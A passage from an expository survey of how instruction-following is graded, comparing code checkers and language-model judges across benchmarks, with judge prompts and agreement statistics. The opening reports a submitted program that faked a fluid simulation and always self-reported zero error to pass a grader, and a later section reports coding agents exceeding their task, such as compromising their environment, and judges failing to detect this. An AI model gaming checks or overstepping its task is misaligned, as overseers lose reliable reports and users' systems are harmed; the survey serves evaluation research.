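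The researchers logged defects as they came across them and didn't sample verdicts at random, so these counts aren't error rates. The imbalance may also arise because people usually investigate when a strong model fails an easy task, while a false pass looks like an ordinary success.

In one of the two false passes, the task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow, and the grader required the program to report how far its result departed from a physical law. A 134-line program calculated its answers from formulas in the specification instead of running a simulation, and it always reported an error of zero. After the researchers renamed one output, the program passed every check, because the grader relied on the program's own error figure instead of recalculating it. A word-count checker would make the same mistake if it accepted the line "Word count: 180" at the end of a letter without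 counting the words.

### Checkers for mathematics and for code

Math checkers can also reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. They compare a model's final answer with a reference answer, and a simple character-by-character comparison rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time. But on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%.

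Small settings can greatly affect a checker's results. In one audit covered by the survey, researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found that one checker wrongly passed answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. That tolerance may suit measurements, but counts need an exact match.

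Checkers for computer programs tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. They run the program on test cases, and a wrong program passes if none of the cases exposes the fault. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to 80 times as many, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it. A checker that recognises a fixed list of forms tends to reject good responses in other forms, while one that tries a few cases tends to accept bad responses that get those cases right.

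### Checkers that return a degree

Some checkers measure the degree of compliance before they give a verdict. In the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues, models write marketing emails and similar texts with up to 20 constraints each, and code grades 13 of the 21 constraint types. Each checker returns 1.0 for perfect compliance, 0.0 for complete failure, or a value in between.

Developers can use the number to see how far a response missed a constraint. A letter of 203 words and a letter of 400 words both break a limit of 200, but the first needs only a small cut. But Purpura and colleagues convert the number into a verdict by counting 0.5 or more as a pass, which can change what the constraint means. One of their constraints is that no sentence should exceed 25 words. If the checker returns the share of sentences within the limit, a text passes even when half its sentences are too long. All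 seven models met this constraint in more than 99.5% of responses, and a generous cut-off might be part of the reason.

A high cut-off can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues set three of their criteria to pass when at least 90% of cases succeeded. One of these covered 13 circuit designs, so 12 successes earned full marks even though the grader had proved the remaining design wrong. This was the second of their two false passes. They recommend percentage tolerances for numerical agreement but advise against them where one failure proves an error.

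### Checkers written by language models

Language models can write checkers too, but those checkers need testing. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of software repair in which a language model wrote tests, and 61.9% of them were defective and rejected even the reference repair. Such tests are far more complicated than a program that counts bullet points, so the figure is a poor guide to how often simple checkers are defective. It is still a good reason to try every new checker on a response known to be correct.

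Dong and colleagues used a language model to create variants of IFEval prompts, but didn't have it write the code that checks them. The model might change "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words" and update the values that the existing code reads. A second prompt then asked a model to compare the new request with the code and the values and to report any mismatch. In a test with faults planted in 3,000 cases, this review caught 2,997. A model had written the planted faults on request, so they may have been easier to spot than accidental ones.

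### Testing a checker

The simplest test is to run the checker on responses whose correct verdicts are already known. Good examples include responses just inside and just outside each limit, and responses that someone has broken on purpose. For the letter to Ms Okafor, a small set might look like this:

| Test response | Constraint | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
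| Exactly 150 words, or exactly 200 | word count | pass | the code excludes the limits themselves |
| 149 words, or 201 | word count | fail | the count is off by one |
| An empty response | word count | fail | the code treats missing text as a pass |
| The only date is 31 March | date | fail | the code ignores the digit before "1" |
| "1 March" once, and the address 1 Marchmont Road | date | pass | the code ignores the letter after "March" |
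| "1 March" with a line break in the middle | date | pass | the code doesn't normalise spaces |

A person should work out the correct verdicts from the wording of the constraint. If the programmer copies them from the checker's own output, the test will always pass. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested their grader with one of the reference programs that had produced the expected answers. The grader and the program agreed perfectly, although the program contradicted an example in the specification. They noticed only when three models independently produced identical results that differed from the expected ones.

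Agreement among models is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer is right, because models can share a mistake. In one case, three models produced exactly the same currency figures, and the reference was wrong because it used a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the task had repaired a faulty shape before measuring it, and the grading program had not.

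Liu and colleagues also recommend an achievability probe, in which someone follows the instructions exactly as a model would have to and then checks whether the result passes. This differs from testing the reference solution, which may use a method that the instructions don't mention. The first time the researchers ran the probe, they found four numerical tolerances that the prescribed methods couldn't meet, and they deleted one case. For the letter to Ms Okafor, the probe would mean writing it from the agent's notes and running it through every checker. The probe would also have exposed the IFEval prompts that ask for a sentence with commas and also forbid commas.

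Once the checker is in use, people can check a random sample of its verdicts by hand, as Bonás and colleagues did. The sample should include both passes and fails, and it has to be fairly large if errors are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passes are wrong, an evaluator would need to check around 300 passes and find no mistakes.

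## Language-model judges: how they mark a constraint and how often they are right

A model judge can mark the two constraints on the letter to Ms Okafor that depend on meaning, the polite tone and the ban on facts absent from the notes. It needs only a description of each constraint, whereas a code-based checker needs a program. But an evaluator can't find a judge's faults by reading its rules, as they could with a program, so they have to compare its verdicts with human ones to learn how reliable it is. Agreement with humans varies widely between models, prompts and kinds of text.

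### A judge call, step by step

A program first builds the prompt by inserting the criterion and the response into a template. For the tone of the letter, the finished prompt might read:

```
Decide whether the letter below meets one requirement.

To mark the requirement that the tone is polite, a language-model judge should pass the response if a tenant would find every sentence courteous, and fail it if any sentence is curt, sarcastic or accusing. The judge should ignore length, layout and factual accuracy.

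Letter:
[full text of the letter]

Return a JSON object with three fields, in this order:
  evidence   the words that decide the matter, copied exactly
  reason     one sentence
  verdict    PASS or FAIL
```

The PASS and FAIL lines define "polite" so that the judge doesn't have to set its own standard. The line about what to ignore is meant to keep a letter from passing just because it is well written. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing judges, uses a similar instruction not to reward fluency or style when a response breaks a constraint.

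The judge model then writes its reply. For this letter, a good reply would copy "we would be grateful if you could" as evidence, give the reason that the letter words its requests courteously and apologises for the inconvenience, and end with PASS. The verdict comes last so that it can depend on the reason. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a reason written after the verdict could only justify it. The order probably matters less for models that reason at length before they reply.

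Finally, a program reads the judge's reply, checks that the verdict is one of the two permitted words, and stores it. This step can fail, for example if the judge leaves out a field or invents a third verdict. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of military planning, rejects such replies and asks again. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair the reply and assigns a random verdict if that fails. This suits a test of judges, because a judge then gains nothing from unreadable replies. In ordinary grading, asking again is fairer, since a random verdict could penalise the graded model for the judge's mistake.

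### One criterion per call, or the whole list

A program can send the judge the letter's five constraints in five calls or in one. One call is cheaper because the program sends the letter only once, and the saving grows with the number of constraints. MA-Bench has ten planning scenarios, each with between 74 and 170 pass-or-fail requirements, for a total of 1,257. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded 1,020 planning briefs with one call each. Grading each requirement separately would have taken about 128,000 calls.

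Their judge also keeps its replies short by listing only the requirements that a brief fails, each with a quotation and a reason. The program passes everything else, so a failure that the judge overlooks counts as a pass. Every reply that the researchers accepted listed at least 13 failures.

Peng and colleagues measured how grouping several criteria into one call affects a judge's accuracy. They tested six judge models on long research reports and on transcripts of coding agents, AI systems that read files, run commands and edit code. The score runs from 50 for random guessing to 100 for perfect grading. On the research reports, putting four criteria into each call changed the score by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On the coding transcripts, every judge did worse with four or five criteria in a call than with one. With five, Seed 2.0 Pro's score fell by 25.8 points and GLM-5.1's by 35.4.

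The exact losses are uncertain because the researchers used only a fifth of their data for this test. If violations were as common in that fifth as in the full set, it contained about 30 violated coding criteria. But the losses are large and affect every judge. Peng and colleagues attribute them to evidence being scattered over a long transcript, which means a grouped call requires several searches through the same text. A 168-word letter doesn't have this problem, so one call for all its judgment constraints would probably be enough.

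Separate calls are easier to justify when a single verdict can greatly change the score. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gives models 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an acquisition offer, and a response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero on the task. Models that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so a judge that wrongly failed a response on one mandatory criterion would remove much of the credit it had earned.

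### Labels, quotations and reference material

Some judges can choose a third label. Lee and colleagues use "yes", "no" and "partial", the last for a constraint the response clearly meets in part. Peng and colleagues allow only two labels because people can apply them more consistently, and because a graded scale would need its own definitions. A third label can still flag cases for a person to review. But if the final score counts passes and fails, someone has to decide in advance which one "partial" counts as, and it is usually a fail.

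Asking the judge for a quotation makes its verdict easier to check. A program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the letter, which catches invented evidence, but it can't tell whether the judge picked the right passage. Quotations help less when something is missing, because no quoted sentence can prove that the text left something out. About 60% of the failed requirements in MA-Bench were plain omissions. For these, the judge can only quote the nearest passage and explain what it lacks.

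A judge may also need material besides the response, such as the agent's notes for the letter's fifth constraint. In MA-Bench, where the source documents are up to 243,000 characters long, experts instead wrote each requirement so that a judge can apply it to the brief alone. The prompt stays short and the verdicts don't depend on how well the judge reads the documents, but any error in a requirement carries over into the verdicts. The mandatory criteria in KWBench describe particular mistakes that experts expect, such as accepting a job candidate's claim about a rival offer without testing it. This gives a judge something more specific to look for than "shows good judgment".

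### How often judges are right on single constraints

MCJudgeBench tests whether judges can mark each constraint correctly when a response has to meet several. Lee and colleagues took 141 instructions, with 653 constraints in total, from two earlier benchmarks, ComplexBench and InFoBench. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the responses. A stronger model would have met nearly every constraint, leaving few failures for the judges to find.

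People then labelled every constraint. Three annotators independently labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88. One instruction was to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response was "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The annotators marked the sentence count and the grammar as "yes" and the ban on "e" as "no". Across the benchmark, they gave 555 "yes" labels, 65 "no" and 33 "partial".

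Seven models served as judges, and four of them were tested both with and without reasoning, for a total of 11 configurations. Each judge received the instruction, the response and the full list of constraints in one call. The table also includes an imaginary judge that answers "yes" to everything.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Labels that varied over five repeats | Labels that changed with the prompt's layout |
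|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| *Always "yes"* | – | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
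| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% |

Accuracy is the share of the 653 constraints on which the judge gave the same label as the annotators. It ranges from 0.770 to 0.858 across the 11 configurations. The imaginary judge, which reads nothing, gets 555 labels right, an accuracy of 0.850. Only three configurations beat it, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gets about five more labels right.

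The real judges are still more useful than one that never finds a violation. Accuracy hides this because "yes" makes up 85% of the labels, so a judge that finds many of the violations but also raises some false alarms can end up with a lower accuracy than one that finds none. A second measure, macro-F1, gives each label equal weight. For each label, let *P* be the share of the judge's uses of that label that were correct, and *R* the share of the constraints with that true label that the judge found. Then

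F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values for "yes", "partial" and "no". The imaginary judge has an F1 of 0.919 on "yes" and 0 on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.306. All 11 configurations do better. The order also changes, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning moving to the top at 0.637. GPT-5.2 without reasoning, second from the bottom on accuracy, comes within 0.006 of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

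Even 0.637 is a modest score, because the judges recognised "yes" reliably but "no" less well and "partial" worst of all. Most judges labelled a partly met constraint "yes" more often than "partial". Under pass-or-fail grading, where a partly met constraint counts as a fail, each of those "yes" labels would be a false pass.

Two features of the test make the judges look worse than they might in practice. Labelling a "no" constraint "partial" counts as an error, although both labels would lead to a fail. If the two labels were merged, some configurations would gain accuracy, while the imaginary judge would stay at 0.850. Macro-F1 also gives a third of its weight to only 33 "partial" constraints, so small differences in it are weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

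Reasoning raised the macro-F1 of all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, by 0.018 to 0.051, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.855 to 0.836.

### When the same judge changes its mind

Lee and colleagues also checked whether judges repeat their own labels. They ran each judge five times on the same prompt at a temperature of 1.0, which allows some randomness in the choice of words. Between 2.9% and 35.4% of the constraints received different labels in different runs. The two small open models were the least stable.

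In a separate test at temperature 0, the researchers changed only the layout of the prompt, by reordering the constraints, reformatting the list, or moving the sections. This changed 2.9% to 10.5% of the labels. Rephrasing or rearranging the response, in ways that people had confirmed didn't affect any constraint, changed 3.6% to 7.5% of them.

The figures for the five repeats look larger partly because five runs offer more chances to disagree. Any two runs disagreed on 1.6% to 18.1% of the constraints. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, two runs disagreed on 1.6%, while a new layout changed 5.7% of its labels. An evaluator who only repeats the same prompt could therefore overestimate the judge's consistency.

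When a new layout changed whether a label was right, usually 40% to 60% of the changes were corrections and the rest were new errors. No layout was clearly better, so the changes are mostly noise. A judge can also be stable without being good. The imaginary judge, for example, never changes a label. For several of the commercial models, changes of layout or wording affected constraints on faithfulness to a supplied text, such as the letter's fifth constraint, more than most others.

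Some apparent changes were failures to follow the output format. Llama's 10.5% rises to 27.6% if unreadable replies count as changes.

### Research reports and agent transcripts

The responses in MCJudgeBench are short, but many evaluations now cover work that takes an AI system hundreds of steps. Peng and colleagues collected 1,615 criteria for research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and 843 for coding transcripts, which average 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every criterion as satisfied or not, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

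The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of satisfied criteria that the judge passes and the share of violated criteria that it fails. A judge that always answers "satisfied" scores 50. Its plain accuracy on the coding criteria would be 82.8%, because 698 of the 843 are satisfied.

| Judge, with one criterion per call | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
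|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

These results are much better than the MCJudgeBench results would suggest. The best judge matched people on research reports and came within about a point of them on coding transcripts, even though the comparison slightly favours people because the final labels came from their own. Differences in method may explain the gap. Peng and colleagues used two labels, one criterion per call and mostly stronger models, and they removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. The scores therefore apply to clear criteria, and a judge may do considerably worse on a question like "is the report insightful?"

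Two kinds of error were common. In the first, the judge treated meeting part of a requirement as meeting all of it. One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Another criterion limited all information to 2019–2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a report that stated this time frame but also used older evidence.

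In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described certain GitHub filters because it didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard, a requirement that wasn't in the criterion. A related error is to apply a general rule in place of the written one. When a criterion required output in Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user's prompt was in English.

Strictness varied with the task as well as the model. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts, often treating optional steps as compulsory, but accepted near misses on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did roughly the reverse. Adding an instruction to pass only explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a prompt tuned for one judge will suit another.

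The leading judges also made mostly different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap in errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. A second judge from another developer could therefore reveal many of the first one's errors, though someone still has to decide which judge is right when they disagree.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps less. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and the calls are independent, a majority of *k* calls (for odd *k*) is right with probability

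*P*ₖ = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *k*/2

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* calls out of *k*. With three calls, a *p* of 0.8 becomes 0.896, but a *p* of 0.3 becomes 0.216. Voting makes a judge more reliable on criteria that it usually gets right and less reliable on those that it usually gets wrong. On coding transcripts, five votes raised the scores of five of the six judges by 0.3 to 4.3 points, and further votes added little. The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, lost 3.6 points with nine votes.

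### Rare violations in long logs

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* shows how misleading a high rate of agreement can be. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, look for actions by coding agents that go beyond the task, such as deleting unrelated files. Code detects most of them. A judge reads the logs for the other four checks, and three people labelled 200 runs to test it. The judge they chose, Gemini 3 Flash, had the following results:

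| Check | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the required files and no others | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| The agent did what the user asked | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| The agent left the computing environment intact | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| The agent used a reasonable amount of resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two graders for chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

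Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept their number of flags but assigned them at random. When violations are rare, two graders who flag almost nothing will agree on most runs by chance, so *P*ₑ is close to 1.

Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero values mainly to this effect. On the environment check, the judge and the annotators agreed on 92.5% of the 200 runs, so they disagreed on 15. If kappa was calculated on the same runs, they didn't flag any of the same violations, because even one shared violation would have raised kappa above zero. The same holds for the check on resources.

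The sample thus provides no evidence that the judge can find these two kinds of violation. Yet one of the paper's main findings is based on this judge's verdicts: that an agent compromised its environment in 53% of runs in one setting. A better test would have included more runs in which people had already found violations.

The disagreements occurred mostly in runs with very long logs. The check on whether the agent did what the user asked also combines every requirement of the task into one verdict. The judge did well on the narrower question of whether the agent read the required files, where it had a list of files to compare against.

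### Responses written to satisfy or break a constraint

A test can avoid the shortage of violations by creating them. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of long conversations, paired 500 constraints from real chats with 500 tasks. For each pair, two different models each wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. The researchers then gave the answers to four judges.

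The judges correctly marked 98.1% to 98.8% of the answers that violated a constraint but only 84.9% to 91.1% of those that satisfied it. Taken at face value, these figures mean the judges rarely gave a false pass but fairly often gave a false fail, the opposite of the leniency in MCJudgeBench.

How the researchers produced the answers explains at least some of this. When a model breaks a rule on purpose, the violation is usually obvious, whereas the partly met constraints in MCJudgeBench came from real attempts to follow them. Some answers that were supposed to satisfy a constraint may also have failed to, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand, so some of the apparent false fails may have been correct.

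The choice of constraints also helped the judges. Canaverde and colleagues had earlier discarded constraints on which three judge models often disagreed, and those three models are among the four judges tested here. The results are good evidence that judges notice blatant violations of clear constraints, but little evidence of how they handle borderline cases. A letter that swears at Ms Okafor is easy to fail, but the violations a judge has to catch in practice are closer to "As we have already explained to you".

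### The same verdict for different reasons

Some judges hardly ever change their verdicts, but this consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models judge 320 texts from two simulated human-resources applications, a performance review and a career statement. Each judge marked every text 90 times at temperature 0 and gave a reason each time. On average, a judge's repeated verdicts on a criterion agreed more than 99% of the time.

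The judges' reasons agreed far less across runs than their verdicts did. Shergadwala's program extracted the core of each reason, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped those with nearly the same meaning. Shergadwala measured stability as the share of runs in the largest group. For the 200-word limit in the performance review, that share was 19%, because the judges kept giving the same verdict but cited different word counts, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another.

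At most one of those counts can be right, so most of the stated reasons were false even where the verdict was correct. The verdict held because both numbers are below 200, but an error of that size could have changed it for a text of 199 words. The stated count is therefore no reason to trust the verdict, and someone who reads only one run wouldn't notice the problem.

It is less worrying when a judge gives different reasons across runs for a constraint on tone. A judge that cites a polite letter's apology in one run and its thanks in another may be right both times. The largest group of runs with the same reason contained 71% of the runs for "constructive tone" in the performance review and 47% for "motivational tone" in the career statement. The grouping is strict, so a change of wording can count as a new reason.

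Shergadwala didn't measure whether the verdicts were correct, and the judges included older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With any model, though, repeating a call only shows whether the judge is consistent. A judge that always passes tone constraints would be perfectly consistent on them, even when its verdicts were wrong.

### Agreement with experts

Experts disagree about many constraints, which limits how well any judge can do. Four military planners independently graded 190 verdicts from MA-Bench using the same information as the judge, GPT-5.6. They split two against two on 26 verdicts. On the other 164, the judge agreed with the majority 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54. The planners' average kappa with one another was 0.43. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues added the judge to the panel as a fifth grader, the panel's overall agreement fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.41.

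The researchers conclude that the judge grades like a fifth planner, which is roughly fair. A stricter comparison leaves out one planner at a time and uses the majority of the other three as the standard. Against that standard, the omitted planner had an average kappa of 0.52 and the judge 0.46. The researchers also used this sample to choose the judge and its prompt, which probably raised the judge's measured agreement slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 reached kappas of only 0.43 and 0.34 against the planners' majority.

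The judge did worst on criteria that describe a mistake. In 22 verdicts on the most serious of these, the planners found the mistake about twice and the judge about ten times. The wording was partly responsible, because a "pass" on these criteria meant that the mistake was present, and some were worded the other way round until the researchers corrected them. Any requirement the judge left out of its list also counted as a pass, which for these criteria recorded a mistake in the brief. It is safer to word every criterion so that a pass is a good result.

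The choice of judge mattered less for ranking models. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded all the briefs and agreed with GPT-5.6 on 84% of the verdicts. It was more lenient, but by a similar amount for every model, so the two rankings were nearly the same. None of the three judges favoured models from its own developer by more than 0.03 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1.

### How far a reference answer can replace a stronger judge

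With enough guidance, a cheap judge can grade as consistently as an expensive one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six inexpensive configurations of two models answered the questions and then graded all the answers by assigning points from a rubric. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and those between the judges explained 0.2%. Making a judge reason harder changed its average mark by at most 0.6% of full marks. Six configurations of stronger models gave similar marks.

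Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and found that nearly all its benefit came from the official answer. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had only the official answer. When they had neither the official answer nor the rest of the rubric, reliability fell to 0.628 and the average mark rose by 0.074.

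The experiment had no human graders, so it mostly shows that the judges agreed with one another. Lin also included blank answer sheets, which always received zero, and the official answers, which received 99% of full marks on average. These results rule out gross errors but don't show how well the judges marked the answers in between. The judges also scored the questions on several levels, so the figures don't translate directly into rates of false passes and false fails.

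Human-written criteria also made judges far more accurate in RubricBench. But judges still differ when the criteria are good. On the coding transcripts, where every judge had clear criteria from the same source, Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4. Searching a long transcript for evidence is harder than comparing a short answer with an official one.

For the letter to Ms Okafor, the agent's notes serve largely as an official answer. A judge can compare each sentence of the letter with the notes and see that they don't mention gas bills, so a cheap model may well be good enough for the fifth constraint. Politeness has no official answer, so Lin's result is a weaker reason to use the cheap model for that constraint without first checking its verdicts against people's.

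## Choosing between code and a judge for each constraint

For the letter to Ms Okafor, it seems obvious to use code to check the word count, bullet points and date, and a judge to check the tone and facts. A few research teams have tested this kind of split by running both kinds of grader on the same responses. Their results support using code for counting and a judge for style, but they support the split less clearly for format and required content.

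### Both graders on the same pairs of responses

*VerIF* compares graders by how often they prefer a response that meets every constraint in an instruction to one that breaks at least one. The judges were QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, and Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't. For the code-only grader, a language model wrote a checker for every constraint, even those about style. The combined grader used code for the constraints that code could check and QwQ-32B for the rest.

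| Grader | Worse response breaks only code-checkable constraints | Worse response breaks only judgment constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

These percentages are below the 50% that guessing would get when choosing between two responses, probably because of ties. A grader that gives both responses the same verdicts has no preference, and the paper doesn't state how it scored such pairs. It is far more plausible that ties counted as wrong than that they earned half a point, because with half points, code could have scored 13.2% only by preferring the worse response in at least 73.6% of the pairs. If so, QwQ-32B's 31.5% means that it identified the better response in under a third of the pairs, but not that two-thirds of its verdicts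 were wrong, since the remaining pairs may include ties.

The pairs come from IFBench, a benchmark that Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. It is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, which contains only code-checkable constraints. The *Agentic Reward Modeling* benchmark has 444 pairs, with three to five constraints per instruction, and in 264 of them the worse response breaks just one constraint. GPT-4o wrote the constraints and the responses, and an automated check determined which responses met every constraint, so some of the labels may be wrong. If the check miscounted the words in a response, a program that counted them correctly would be marked wrong.

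The results by type are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Code scored higher than QwQ-32B on keywords (76% to 36%), length (53% to 29%) and format (39% to 29%), while QwQ-32B scored higher on style (73% to 18%) and content (31% to 8%). The judge did well only on style, and neither grader did well on content, such as a topic that the response has to cover. Code led by just ten points on format, which the main text of *VerIF* counts as code-checkable. But the appendix groups format with content and style in the training data, because Python can't easily verify requirements such as a hierarchical structure.

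### What newer judges have changed

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the same two judges alongside newer ones in *IF-RewardBench*. The benchmark has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Two people independently marked each constraint, except where an instruction came with its own checking script. Other people graded the responses to provide a human baseline. In the table, the F1 score measures how well a grader recognises violations. The ranking correlation is 1 when the grader orders the responses to an instruction exactly as the reference labels do, and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

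| Grader | F1 on violated constraints | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The newer judges find many more violations, and Gemini 3 Pro comes fairly close to people at finding them. Judges now generally do best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and social situation, where they also fall furthest behind people. In the earlier test, QwQ-32B did better on style than on any other type of constraint. This reversal may be due to the labels, because a model produced those in the earlier test and a judge could score well on style by matching that model's style judgments, whereas people produced Wen and colleagues' style labels.

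This weakens the case for using code to check length and format but doesn't overturn it, because Wen and colleagues didn't compare the judges with code. They also found that responses from stronger models were harder to judge. Better judges may therefore gain less in practice than the table suggests, because they will also be grading better models.

A model judge and code checkers can give similar overall results when grading requirements on computer programs. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 530 problems, a judge's results aligned closely with those of checkers that run the code. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of their verdicts on individual constraints would be, because opposite errors can cancel out in the totals.

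### When code can inspect what the judge can't

The evidence a grader can inspect may matter more than whether the grader is a program or a model. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built *OpenComputer*, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, which AI agents operate through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On 120 completed tasks, the researchers compared a hard-coded verifier and a model judge with human annotators, using the same checklist for both. The verifier matched the human verdict on the whole task in 113 cases, and the judge did in 95. On individual checklist items, the verifier matched the annotators 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%.

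The verifier could query the application by reading the browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file, depending on the program. The judge had only the log of the agent's reasoning and actions and some screenshots, though it could ask for more screenshots. If an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshots look almost identical, but the saved file is different. In a terminal, the relevant line may have scrolled off the screen.

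The experiment therefore doesn't compare code and a model on equal evidence. A judge that received the cell contents as text might well have caught the spreadsheet error. The result strongly supports having a program fetch the application's state, whether code or a model then grades it.

The verifier also needed a good deal of repair. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly easy tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with a language model's, item by item. They disagreed on at least one item in 159 tasks, and the checker was at fault in 76 of these. An automated procedure fixed 68 of the 76, most of them at the first attempt. On the 120 tasks that people had graded, the checkers' agreement with them rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The model judge agreed with people on 95 of those tasks (79.2%), so more than half of the verifier's final lead came from debugging. Comparing the checkers with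 the judge helped find the checkers' mistakes even though the judge was less accurate, but this method can't expose a mistake that both make.

The choice of tasks also favored code, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with requirements that no checker could fully test, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. The judge might have done better than code on tasks like those.

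### Sending each constraint to a grader

A system that uses both code and a judge has to assign each constraint to one of them, which is called routing. The simplest way is to fix the assignments in advance. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this in *MAXIFE*, a benchmark with 47 types of instruction in 23 languages. Code grades categories such as length, keywords and format, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grades style and tone. In samples that people also graded, the judge agreed with them 97.3% of the time in the languages with the most digital resources and 94.6% in those with the fewest. The code had to be adapted to different languages, because Bengali has its own numerals and Chinese and Japanese use full-width punctuation. If the code enforced a ban on commas by looking only for the English comma, it would pass a Chinese text that contained Chinese commas.

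Fixed routes work if the evaluator writes the constraints. Users' requests can contain anything, so a language model usually has to choose the route. For requests from real conversations, *VerIF* uses three prompts in turn:

1. The first asks a model to list the constraints that the request states, one per checker.
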